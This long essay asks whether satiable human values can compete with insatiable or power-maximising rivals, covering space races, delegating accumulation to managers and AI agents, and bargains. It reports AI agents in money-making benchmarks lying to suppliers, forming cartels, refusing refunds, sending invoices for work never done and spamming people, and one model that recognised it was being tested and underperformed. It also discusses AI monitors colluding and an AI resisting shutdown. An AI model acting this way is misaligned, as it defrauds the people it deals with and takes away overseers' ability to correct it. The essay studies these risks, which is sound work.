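Suppose people have 99 units of resources and the rival has 1. If people use nine tenths of theirs for themselves and invest the rest, their 9.9 units compete with the rival's 1. The rival ends up with about 9% of the influence, although it started with 1%.

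| Fraction of their resources that people invest for the future | Rival's eventual share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

Christiano replies that this is a one-time loss. Once people have set aside the 9.9 units, they can use them to copy the rival as well as they could have with 99, so the rival's share stays at 9%. The satiable agent that spent exactly 1 unit a year likewise lost a fifth of its relative wealth and no more.

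The reply works only if people don't spend the part they invest. If they instead spend 1% of all their wealth every year while the rival spends nothing, the rival's share grows from 1% to 50% in about 460 years.

Christiano also replies that people can tax those who save. If people spend 1% of their wealth a year, for example, a yearly tax of 1% on the rival's wealth is enough to stop it from gaining share.

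*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) derives a similar condition for competing AI systems. Generous systems leave a share x of their resources to humans, and selfish systems leave nothing. Monitors catch a selfish system with probability q and take a fraction σ of its resources. The selfish systems spread if σq is less than x. If the generous systems leave 10% to humans and the penalty is half of a selfish system's resources, the monitors have to catch at least one in five selfish systems to stop them from spreading.

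Enforcement becomes harder if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because selfish monitors don't report anyone. Suppose honest monitors would catch 40% of selfish systems, and the other numbers stay the same. Selfish systems then die out if they start as less than half of the population, but take over if they start as more than half. People who want to rely on such a tax need to introduce it before the savers have much influence over its enforcement.

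Wei Dai objected that even a one-time loss could be a disaster. If people thought carefully, they might conclude they should care far more about the distant future than they do now, but by then they could have lost most of their influence over it. Christiano agreed that people might ruin their long-term prospects by not understanding or caring about them.

How bad the loss is depends on which values turn out to be right. In the last row of the table, people keep 9% of the influence. They lose about nine tenths of what they could have had if their considered values are linear, but if everything they want takes a millionth of all resources, they still have 90,000 times as much as they need.

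### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Carl Shulman described a similar contest in 2012. Two neighbouring civilisations start to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Locusts might seem certain to take nearly everything, since the Eudaimonians stop to build homes and the Locusts move on.

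Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians can be almost exactly as fast. They first expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start using their resources to create happy lives. Each self-copying probe has to carry instructions for this second stage, but these might add only a billionth to the enormous amount of technical and astronomical data that any probe needs. The instructions could even be a single command to obey orders that arrive later.

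Data would also be a tiny part of a probe's mass, so Shulman guessed that carrying the instructions might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. At that rate, when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light years behind. Travelling at nearly the speed of light, they would arrive about four days later.

Whether such delays matter depends on how far apart the two civilisations started. Suppose their homes are 10 light years apart, all the probes leave at the same moment, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. Each civilisation then has a head start of up to 10 years towards galaxies on its own side. The table shows the share of space within 10 billion light years that the Eudaimonians would win if the universe were not expanding.

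| How much slower the Eudaimonians are | Delay after 10 billion light years | Eudaimonians' share |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 4 days | 49.96% |
| One part in 10 billion | 1 year | 46% |
| One part in a billion | 10 years | 12.5% |
| One part in 100 million | 100 years | 0.01% |

With Shulman's figure, the contest is practically a tie, but a penalty a thousand times larger would lose the Eudaimonians most of the universe. Their best protection is random delays, because collisions with dust and differences in the distances between stars will slow some probes more than others. If these delays are typically around a thousand years, a further delay of 100 years hardly matters, and the Eudaimonians would win about 47% of the races to the farthest galaxies even in the last row.

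The expansion of the universe also limits the damage from a small speed penalty, because distant galaxies are moving away from us and the most distant ones are already out of reach. Anders Sandberg puts the limit at about 15 billion light years for a traveller at the speed of light (Sandberg (2018), *Space races*), so the race ends before a very small difference in speed can produce a large gap in distance. Without this limit, even the smallest penalty would eventually be fatal. After a trillion trillion light years, a probe that is slower by one part in a trillion would be a trillion light years behind, and the faster civilisation would have closed in around the slower one.

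The Eudaimonians also have to remain Eudaimonians. Living things make copying errors when they reproduce, so a species that spread over billions of years might evolve into Locusts. Shulman thought that machines could largely avoid this by storing several copies of their instructions and correcting any differences. If each of three copies has a one in a million chance of an error at a particular point, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about three in a trillion. This protects the wording of a goal very well, but if the probes can learn, they may come to interpret the same words differently.

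### Burning the cosmic commons

Shulman was responding to Robin Hanson's argument in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Hanson imagines colonists who send "seeds" to unclaimed stars, grow there for a while and then send out more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in the unclaimed stars, and the colonists differ in what they want. After enough generations, the only colonists left at the frontier are descendants of those who did whatever made them move fastest.

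Life at such a frontier is extremely wasteful. Hanson shows that, on average, only one of a colony's seeds survives to found another colony, so a colony might launch a trillion seeds to replace itself once. If two survived, some colonists could trade part of that growth for speed, and their descendants would become the new frontier. Colonists who fall behind inherit the same preferences and use up what they have trying to catch up. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks behind.

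Shulman accepted that the Eudaimonians would burn some resources too. Early on, a little extra speed can win many galaxies, so burning a star for fuel may win them resources that support far more than the star could have. The gain shrinks as the universe fills up. At the last galaxy there is nowhere left to go, so only a Locust has a reason to burn it.

Hanson replied that the plan could work if the Eudaimonians controlled a large part of the initial frontier. They would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and use a star for their own purposes only once it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

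Hanson described something similar in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008). Colonists can stay competitive for a long time even if they occasionally leave a tiny fraction of their resources behind for settlers who have given up on the race, because competition selects against this only weakly. The settlers could soon fill the region behind the frontier, and in Hanson's scenario defending a developed star takes far fewer resources than conquering it. What happens in most of the universe would then depend on what the fastest colonists happened to leave behind, which might be almost anything, including settlers who want very little.

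Hanson and Sandberg disagree about how much competition there would be among colonists as they spread. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably travel a million light years in one trip, so colonists must make many short hops. Sandberg considers probes that fly directly to distant galaxies, perhaps with stops about 300 million light years apart. Crossing 10 billion light years takes about 30 generations with such stops, but a billion generations with hops of 10 light years. If wasteful colonists multiply 0.1% faster per generation, they gain only 3% on the others in 30 generations, but completely replace them in a billion.

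Sandberg also calculates that fast expansion needs only a small part of the resources it makes available. If people could turn matter into energy perfectly, one solar system would be enough to send more than 500 trillion kilograms of probes to every star in a supercluster of 10¹⁵ stars, at 96% of the speed of light. Sandberg therefore doesn't expect the race to waste much of the universe. The main exception is a race between rivals who have all reached the highest possible speed. They might keep launching probes as "lottery tickets", in the hope that one arrives first.

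But a race that wastes little may still have a very unequal result. If two groups start from the same place and each knows what the other is doing, the richer one can send equally heavy probes to all the same destinations at a slightly higher speed and get everything. In that case, a satiable agent with 44% of the resources that copied its rival might get none of the galaxies, rather than 44% of them, unless both sides reach the maximum speed and luck decides who arrives first.

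A poorer group can sometimes win by planning better. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes straight to a destination 200 light years away, and they arrive after 240 years. Its poorer rival would need 361 years for the same trip. If the rival first gathers resources from nearby stars, it can launch much faster probes and arrive after 214 years. But the richer group could easily have copied this plan, and would then have won.

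### Whether a satiable agent would bother

The Eudaimonians are insatiable. They want as many happy people as possible, so they have the same reason to expand as someone who wants as many paperclips as possible. Shulman's case shows that insatiable agents who need resources at the end of the race can compete with agents who care only about the race itself. It doesn't show that satiable agents would take part.

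An agent that wants one star system for its own use could launch the same probes as the Eudaimonians, but it would have no use for the galaxies the probes would reach. It might still want those galaxies for safety, or in case it later decides it wants more.

Safety is a strong reason to expand only if defence is difficult. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) notes that an invading fleet must also accelerate the fuel it will use to brake. A ship that brakes from 87% of the speed of light with a fusion rocket must set out with about 64,000 times the mass of its cargo, by Sandberg's formula. If this keeps invaders away, owning a million more galaxies adds almost nothing to the agent's safety. If attackers have the advantage, the agent may need close to half of all resources to be safe, and would then have to expand as fast as its rival.

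Expansion also creates dangers, since distant settlements may become enemies. Suppose a satiable agent is 99.9% safe at home. If expanding would halve the remaining danger but add a 0.1% chance that a new settlement returns to destroy it, the agent is better off staying at home. An agent with linear values would readily accept the extra risk, because it stands to gain billions of times what it has now. Satiable agents may therefore start late or not at all, even when they could expand as fast as anyone.

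Some agents have a better reason to expand, which is that they might change their minds after further reflection. People who are content with one star system today might decide in a thousand years that they were wrong, and that a universe full of happy lives would be much better. If their surplus has no other use and the probes are harmless, even a 1% chance of such a change is enough reason to launch them. The probes could occupy the galaxies and leave them unused until instructions arrive.

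This reason applies only to agents that want to act on whatever they would conclude after further thought. Many people want this, at least when they are uncertain, but a machine that wants one car to stay red does not. It has reason to prevent its goals from changing, because the car might not stay red if the machine came to want something else.

If the probes aren't harmless, even someone who wants to keep an open mind has to weigh a small danger to the life they have now against a small chance of needing the galaxies later. The two values may have no common scale, which is the problem the imaginary parliament of moral theories was meant to handle.

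Without expanding rivals, people could take their time, since a century of thought would waste only about a ten-millionth of the available resources. But if the Locusts live 10 light years away and launch immediately, people who think for a century first will lose nearly every race that luck doesn't decide. To compete, they would have to launch first and think afterwards, and make sure that their probes would still obey them. People who are cautious about irreversible decisions may find that very hard to accept.

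### Rivals that want to burn everything

Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk raises a problem for strategy stealing that even patient, insatiable agents would face. If a utilitarian competes with a machine that wants paperclips, both need resources left at the end. Neither wants to burn a galaxy just to reach the next one slightly sooner, and if competition pushes them to do so, both gain by agreeing to stop. A power maximiser has no reason to agree, because it wants to do what the others see as waste. Carlsmith compares bargaining with it to cooperating with an opponent that always betrays you.

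A power maximiser's gain from burning resources depends on the physics of fast travel. The table shows how far a probe falls behind light on a trip of 10 million light years. The first column gives the probe's kinetic energy as a multiple of the energy in its mass.

| Energy of motion | Speed, as a percentage of the speed of light | Arrival after the light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 1.5 million years |
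| 9 | 99.5% | 50,000 years |
| 99 | 99.995% | 500 years |
| 999 | 99.99995% | 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in energy saves much less travel time than the one before. But if the first to arrive keeps the galaxy, arriving 495 years earlier may be enough to win it. The others then have to match the power maximiser's speed or lose the galaxy.

On Sandberg's estimates, agents with satiable values can usually copy an insatiable rival's strategy and still have enough resources left to satisfy those values. Launching probes takes a tiny part of what a galaxy contains, and dust and radiation probably limit how fast probes can travel, however much fuel they use. Once everyone travels at that maximum speed, a power maximiser gains nothing by burning more fuel per probe. It has a large advantage only if there is some way to turn most of a galaxy into a useful amount of extra speed, probes or military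 strength. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know whether there is.

He lists other advantages that ruthless agents might have. They can lie and cheat, or use methods that cause terrible suffering. They don't have to protect frail biological humans. If they don't care whether their successors share their values, they also save the resources that anyone who wants a particular kind of future has to spend on checking. A satiable agent could have some of these advantages, but a contented human society would probably lack nearly all of them.

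A power maximiser can appear without anyone building one on purpose. Carlsmith suggests that agents may gain a small advantage whenever they start to value money, territory or influence for its own sake, so competition could gradually push them all that way. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge describes the fear that AI systems will copy themselves so quickly that they compete just to survive, lose whatever values people gave them and all become the same kind of power maximiser.

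Carlsmith admits that his argument is slightly unfair to strategy stealing, because he can choose the possible rival that is hardest to copy, and real competition may never produce that rival. Shulman's error-correcting probes would also make the gradual route much slower, and selection has little time to work in a civilisation with only 30 generations of probes.

Hanson's 2008 chapter suggests that people who want to ban power maximisers or limit their growth have to act early. While the economy around Earth is still growing quickly, richer and more advanced ships can overtake any colonists who break the rules. Once growth slows and the fastest colonists are far enough away, nobody can catch them, so people would have to choose the rules before they had any experience of what they were trying to prevent.

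Power maximisers could emerge among companies, governments, settlements or even the parts of a single AI system, so the authorities would have to watch all of them for as long as the rules were needed. Carlsmith warns that people who ask for such control tend to imagine their favourite version of it rather than the tyranny or stagnation they might get. The rules also wouldn't bind aliens, and a civilisation that had restrained its own growth could lose to alien power maximisers. Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that we won't meet any.

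How much control is worth accepting depends partly on how bad the alternative is. Carlsmith points out that power maximisers would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and outwit one another, and that consciousness might come with that intelligence. Their world could be as varied as an ecosystem and contain as much suffering. He thinks completely unrestrained competition might well be terrible.

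The commenter who put the expected loss from unchecked power maximisers at about 20% seems to assume that they do little harm if defence has the advantage. That is about right for someone with satiable values who holds one well-defended star system. Someone with linear values would lose more, because power maximisers can also claim empty galaxies without attacking anyone. If they claimed half of the galaxies that way whenever defence had the advantage, the expected loss would be 20% plus half of the remaining 80%, or 60%.

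## Delegating accumulation to growth-seeking agents

Satiable agents that would rather not compete with power maximisers themselves could hand their surplus to a growth-seeking agent to compete for them, and live on part of the proceeds. A growth-seeking agent is a person, institution or AI system charged with increasing resources without an upper limit.

### Labour, values and the thing valued

Joe Carlsmith's talk offers a way to describe this arrangement. When parents hire a security guard to watch over their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values that direct it, and the children are the thing valued. This can work even if the guard doesn't love the children and the parents don't know how to fight.

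Carlsmith expects machines to eventually outdo biological humans at almost every kind of work. Human values could still compete if people kept directing the machines' labour. People often imagine a version of this in which everyone has an AI assistant that makes money and fights wars for them, then brings back resources for them to spend however they like. Carlsmith thinks this picture has many problems, and he isn't sure that an agent's values can be separated so cleanly from its abilities.

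A contented family may leave its surplus idle or invest it carelessly, and a keen manager would do neither. But the manager still has to work within the family's values, so if the family won't tolerate lying, its manager can't lie even though a rival's manager may. The manager will also want a fee, and taking 1% of the fund each year slows its growth as much as the family spending that 1% would.

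### What the contract has to settle

In economics, the principal is the person for whom someone else acts. The principal and the manager have to agree on four terms, any of which can fail: what the manager should do (the mandate), when it should stop (the stopping rule), who gets what it earns (the claim on the proceeds) and how the principal can remove it (the means of dismissal).

Principals need mandates they can check, so they tend to specify something easy to count. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop for about a month, with instructions to generate profits by stocking popular products and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. To earn another half per cent, a manager that cares only about profit might pollute the lake where the principal swims. A principal with linear values might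 accept that, but a satiable one has no use for the extra profit and would miss the lake. Satiable principals therefore have more reason to add prohibitions to a mandate, which may slow the manager down.

A stopping rule is easy to write if the principal wants resources only for its own use, because the manager can stop at the saturation point. If the principal also wants protection, the amount it needs may rise with its rivals' wealth, so a rule to stop once the principal is safe may never take effect. A manager who earns a percentage of the fund also loses income by stopping, yet the principal may ask that same manager whether it is safe to stop.

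The claim on the proceeds is worthless if the manager can postpone payment forever. A company can reinvest all its profits for decades, and shareholders without enough votes can't force it to pay a dividend.

Dismissal works only if the principal notices a problem and can still enforce the dismissal. Suppose the manager starts with 100 units and reinvests everything at 5% a year, while the principal keeps 20 units and lives on the returns. After a century, the manager has more than 650 times as much as the principal. To enforce a dismissal, the principal then needs courts and police that are stronger than the manager and still willing to side with the poorer party.

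### A fixed payment or a proportional claim

Suppose a principal needs 1 unit a year and gives a manager 100 units, which earn 5% a year. Under one contract, the manager pays the principal 1 unit at the end of every year. Under the other, the manager pays a fifth of each year's returns, which also comes to 1 unit in the first year. The manager reinvests the rest in both cases.

| Years elapsed | Fund with a fixed payment | Fixed payment as a share of returns | Fund with a proportional claim | Proportional payment per year |
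|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 10,540 | 0.19% | 5,050 | 50.5 |
| 200 | 1.38 million | 0.0014% | 255,000 | 2,551 |

After 200 years, the fixed payment still fully satisfies the principal. But the fund now earns about 69,000 units a year, and whoever owns the remainder decides how almost all of them are used. If the principal owns it, the principal is as rich as the satiable agent that spent 1 unit a year and kept 80% of its rival's wealth. If the manager owns it, the principal has made a very bad deal, because it handed over 100 units for payments worth only 20.

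The proportional claim preserves the principal's share of the returns, but the principal has no use for 2,550 of the 2,551 units it receives in the last row. If it spends them anyway, the fund that was supposed to keep up with rivals ends up with 15%, instead of 80%, of the wealth of a rival that started with 100 units and spent nothing. The principal can avoid this by leaving the surplus invested in its own name.

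At first, a fixed payment is safer than a fifth of the fund's returns. In a year when the fund loses money, the share pays nothing, and a principal with no savings cannot meet its needs. After a century of growth, the share from one good year covers fifty years of needs. If the contract states the fixed payment in money, 2% annual inflation removes more than 98% of its purchasing power over 200 years.

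A satiable principal might therefore do best with a fixed payment that rises with prices, plus ownership of the remainder. The payment covers its current wants, and the remainder matters if the principal later needs protection, comes to want something in fixed supply, or decides after two centuries of thought that a universe full of happy lives would be better.

### Whether a deferential AI can compete

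In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Wei Dai questioned whether an AI that defers to its user could compete over the long term. An AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, which a rival AI that plans for a distant goal can exploit. For example, the user might not understand a subtle strategy and so never let the AI copy it. Dai saw a "fundamental tension" between deference and long-term success, and thought Christiano had no good reason to treat successful copying as the default.

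Christiano replied that he had in mind something more like "Make me money", together with an instruction to keep the user in control of the resulting company and its profits, than an instruction to start a car company because car companies are supposedly profitable. Better still, the user could ask the AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". The AI would then work out the strategy, and the user would decide what to do with the results. These instructions cover the mandate, the claim on the proceeds and, if control includes the power to replace the AI, the means of dismissal, but they contain no stopping rule.

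Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower preferences, such as wanting to schedule an appointment for Tuesday or fix a bug without introducing new ones. People can easily check an AI that does only such things, but it won't outmanoeuvre a superhuman planner. An AI that gathers influence however it judges best might outmanoeuvre one, but is much harder to check. Dai thought Christiano was equivocating, perhaps unintentionally, by relying on narrow preferences to argue that the AI would be safe and broad ones to argue that it would be competitive.

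Christiano answered that the narrow designs were steps in training a more capable system, and that the system people actually used would know everything its rivals knew about which resources were worth having. He also said he meant the preferences users would have on reflection, which can differ from the ones they express.

This makes it more plausible that the AI could compete, but users can rely less on being able to dismiss it. Another commenter noted that people would disagree with their more reflective selves about many things, so an AI that served the reflective self might displease the actual user. Dai added that an AI might resist being switched off by its user if it believed the user would, on reflection, prefer to let it run. Christiano thought that an AI that understood people well would usually be right about how much control they wanted. But when it was wrong, the user would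 have no way to overrule it.

Dai compared the user's position to playing chess against a superhuman program. The player can see that the opponent is gaining an advantage, but can do nothing about it except let another program choose every move. The player can at least tell who won, just as a satiable principal can tell whether its yearly payment has arrived. But the payment only shows that the manager is still willing to pay, and the principal may not discover that it has lost control until it tries to exercise it.

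Christiano was particularly worried that people would give their resources to AI systems with the wrong goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He thought this was worse than dropping out of the competition. In the earlier example, when people with 99 units kept half of them out of the competition, the rival's share rose only from 1% to 2%. If they instead entrusted that half to a manager that secretly shared the rival's goals, just over 50% of the resources would serve those goals.

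### Endowments, foundations and an oil fund

Benjamin Franklin put almost exactly this 200-year calculation into practice. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend to young tradesmen at 5% interest. He expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000, and the rest would grow to about £4 million over the second century. By 1990, Boston's fund held almost $5 million and Philadelphia's a little over $2 million.

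As apprenticeships declined, fewer people met Franklin's conditions for a loan, and Boston's managers put much of the money into a life insurance company instead. Their fund grew larger than Philadelphia's but did less of what Franklin had intended.

University endowments show how hard it is to tell whether growth has become the goal. Harvard's endowment rose from about $5 billion in 1990 to $53 billion in 2024, more than a fourfold increase after inflation, partly because of new gifts. Harvard College's enrollment stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 undergraduates over that period. But the endowment paid out about $2.4 billion in 2024, more than a third of the university's revenue, to support research and financial aid as well as teaching. A university that wants to do more for each student and scientist can use the extra money.

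Better evidence comes from how universities behave after a shock. The economist Jeffrey Brown and colleagues reported in 2014 that US universities cut payouts below the level their own rules called for after bad years in the markets, but didn't raise them above it after good years. They called this endowment hoarding. If endowments existed to protect universities in bad times, payouts should have held up best when other income was falling. The hoarding was strongest where the endowment was close to its value when the current president took office, which suggests that presidents didn't want to be seen to have shrunk it.

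Since 1969, US law has required private foundations to pay out a minimum each year, which is now about 5% of their assets. A foundation that earns 5% after inflation and pays out only the minimum stays the same size. Some founders have also set deadlines for spending everything. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, required his fund to spend all its money within 25 years of his death, and it closed 16 years after he died, in 1948. Bill Gates announced in 2025 that his foundation would spend its money and close by 2045.

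A foundation can also keep its money but stop serving its founder's purposes. Henry Ford II, whose family had created and endowed the Ford Foundation, resigned from its board in 1976 and complained in his letter that the foundation showed little appreciation of the capitalism that had paid for it. He could not dismiss the other trustees.

Norway's oil fund comes closest to a complete contract. Its managers must seek the highest return possible at acceptable risk, but may not invest in tobacco producers or makers of certain weapons. A rule from 2001 limits the government's average spending from the fund to the expected real return, which the government put at 4% until 2017 and has put at 3% since. The state owns the remainder, and parliament can change the rules. At the end of 2024, the fund held nearly 20 trillion kroner, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian, and owned about 1.5% of the world's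 listed shares.

The rule has no stopping point, and Norwegians haven't behaved as if they had one either. The government has spent more from the fund as it has grown, and the fund now pays for roughly a fifth of the state budget. A proportional claim like this keeps the principal's share from vanishing, but it also lets the principal's idea of enough rise with the fund.

Boston's managers and the hoarding universities are fairly good examples of Christiano's point that the organisations that expand tend to be those that value expansion for its own sake. Norway's fund is a partial counterexample, since it has grown enormously under a government that wants the money for pensions and public services. But it started with oil revenue that no competitor could take, invests passively in thousands of companies, and has never had to outgrow an aggressive rival to survive.

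### AI agents told to make money

In early 2025, AI agents were unreliable managers. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine, partly to measure how well they could acquire capital, which many dangerous AI scenarios require. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some models misread delivery schedules or forgot their orders, and some fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered.

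The testing company Andon Labs now runs a harder version, in which a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. This version adds adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. GPT-6 Astra led the scoreboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* in September 2026 with an average final balance of $15,515, 31 times its starting money. The table combines balances and conduct from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The evidence on cartels comes from separate games in which several models sold at the same location.

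| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods they hadn't charged it for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

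Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. In another, it quoted a discount that its supplier had refused to give, and the new supplier matched the discount.

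The models also cheated one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

The most successful model was also the most honest, so a profit mandate didn't require dishonesty, at least in this simulation. But the score measures only money, and four of the five models tried some form of misconduct. Misconduct matters more to a satiable principal than to a linear one, because extra profit adds nothing once a satiable principal's needs are met, while the principal may still be held responsible for its manager's lies.

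Models that suspect they are being tested can distort the results. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and recalled details from the paper describing it. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model took it for a trap. It placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came 12th. Its low score may therefore be weak evidence of how it would run a business it believed to be real.

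Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in real markets that gave each of seven models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had never done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. The experiment cost about $2,800 in computing fees and $360 in other spending.

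Almost all the agents also chose to sleep for most of the experiment, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row. Evidently, an agent told to accumulate without limit won't necessarily keep working at it. A principal could fall behind because its manager cheats, or because its manager does nothing while a rival's manager works.

Andon Labs ran a more tightly controlled test in December 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows that all 15 businesses lost money. Claude's five made 11 sales and lost an average of $203 each, while Gemini's made one sale and lost an average of $256 each. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales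 and an average loss of $89, so leaving the money in the bank would have beaten all three models.

Many good businesses lose money in their first 77 hours, so this test can't show how the same agents would do over a year. The simulated year is also a poor guide to longer periods, because one vending machine can sell only a limited amount. Because all these tests rewarded making as much money as possible, they give no evidence on whether an agent would obey a stopping rule.

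### Whether a delegate's goals would stay fixed

Even a manager that starts out loyal may not stay loyal for two centuries. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would let people build institutions that faithfully pursue a chosen goal for millions of years. People could store the goal as a complete artificial mind and ask that mind how the goal applies to new situations. Error correction would protect the stored data, as it would protect the instructions in Shulman's probes.

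The harder problem is that a competent manager has to keep learning, and learning could change its goals. If an AI's goals are a separate component, new knowledge might leave them untouched. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if AI systems are similar, experience could gradually shift what they want. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes several precautions. The institution could frequently reset systems to a tested state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and run simulated crises to see how each system behaves. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give each the evidence in a different order, and compare their conclusions.

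It could also let the copies vote. Suppose each of five copies has a 10% chance of having drifted. If they drift independently, the chance that a majority has drifted is about 0.9%. If one persuasive argument would sway all five, the chance is still 10%. An institution could protect itself against such arguments by refusing to consider them or, in the extreme case, by halting philosophical or even technological progress. This would suit the machine that wants one car to stay red, but not people who hope to learn what they should want.

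A fund that pursues growth with perfect consistency is dangerous if its principal later wants it to stop, so the principal needs a manager that is stable but can still be redirected. *AGI and Lock-in* describes institutions that resist every change except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Supervisors could check that each system still intends to do what a central authority wants, rather than that it has kept an exact copy of a complicated goal. Such a system would ask for guidance when unsure, and the principal could keep the power to dismiss it.

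*AGI and Lock-in* argues that it is more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal drift it wanted to avoid, but doesn't claim to have ruled out every source of drift. The argument also assumes that the institution already dominates the world. Such an institution can use slow and expensive safeguards because it can forbid rivals to build anything more efficient. A manager hired to compete can't stop rivals from skipping the safeguards and growing faster. If supervision and testing use up 1% of the fund every year, after 200 years the fund will have 13% of the wealth of an otherwise identical rival that skips them.

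If the rival doesn't attack, satiable principals can afford those safeguards more easily than linear ones, because 13% of a huge fortune is still more than they need. They can also reduce their risk by dividing their money among several managers. Suppose each manager has a 0.1% chance per year of turning disloyal and keeping all the money it manages. Over 200 years, a principal with one manager has an 18% chance of losing everything. With ten independent managers, the chance that all ten turn is about one in 26 million, and by then any one of them could cover the principal's needs thousands of times over. A principal with linear values gains nothing on average from the division, since it expects to lose 18% of its wealth either way. If all ten managers are copies of one AI system, however, the same flaw could turn them all at once, and the satiable principal would again have an 18% chance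 of losing everything.

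## Bargains between satiable and insatiable values

A satiable agent could make a deal with an insatiable rival instead of hiring a manager to keep up with it. The agent would give up its claim to most of the universe, which it has no use for, in return for a small guaranteed part.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a society in which most people hold fairly ordinary ethical views and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The first group turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the second takes every other reachable galaxy. If 20 billion galaxies are reachable, the utilitarians give up one galaxy in 20 billion, while everyone else has at least 100 billion stars. Both groups get a future very close to the best possible by their own standards.

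The deal works because the majority places almost all value on the Milky Way and almost none on the next galaxy, while the utilitarians value the two about equally. Many such deals are possible. A million groups that each wanted a galaxy of their own would use 0.005% of the total, although they would all have to tolerate what happened in everyone else's galaxies.

### Why two linear views have little to trade

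Suppose one side wants as many paperclips as possible and the other wants as many staples as possible. If one side gives the other a galaxy, it loses exactly as much as the other gains, so neither can offer the other a bargain.

They can still trade if they want different kinds of galaxy, or want them at different times. They can also look for a way to satisfy both values with the same resources. In Forethought's example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise. Bostrom imagines someone who wants as many duck-like things as possible but isn't sure whether that means walking like a duck or quacking like one. A machine that did both fairly well would be a good compromise.

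If such a hybrid is 90% as good as the ideal by each side's standards, two sides that each control half the universe can both go from 50% to 90% of what they want. They gain nothing if it is only half as good, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect to be the case for most linear views, because the most efficient way to produce one exact kind of value is probably useless for producing another. Similar views may even have less to trade than very different ones. Two people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods can't share a temple, but either could probably make a deal with an environmentalist.

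### A Nash bargain

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers should agree on the deal that gives the largest product of their gains, where each side's gain is measured from what it would expect without a deal. The units don't matter, since doubling all of one side's numbers doubles every product and leaves the best deal the same.

Suppose a satiable value needs a share s = 0.1% of all resources, and a linear value can use everything. If they don't agree, they fight a contest that the satiable side wins with probability p, and the winner takes all. Without a deal, the satiable side's expected satisfaction is p and the linear side's is 1 − p. If the satiable side instead gets a certain share x, up to s, the product of the gains is

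(x/s − p)(p − x).

This is largest at x = p(1 + s)/2, or at x = s if the formula gives more than the satiable side can use.

| Satiable side's chance of winning (p) | Its share under the deal | Its degree of satisfaction | Linear side's share, without and with the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 100% | 50% → 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 100% | 99% → 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 50% | 99.9% → 99.95% |
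| 0.01% | 0.005% | 5% | 99.99% → 99.995% |

In the first row, the satiable side trades an even chance of owning the universe for a guaranteed thousandth of it, and both sides are much better off. The satiable side is fully satisfied as long as its chance of winning is at least about 0.2%, twice the share it needs. Even in the last row, the deal raises its expected satisfaction 500-fold.

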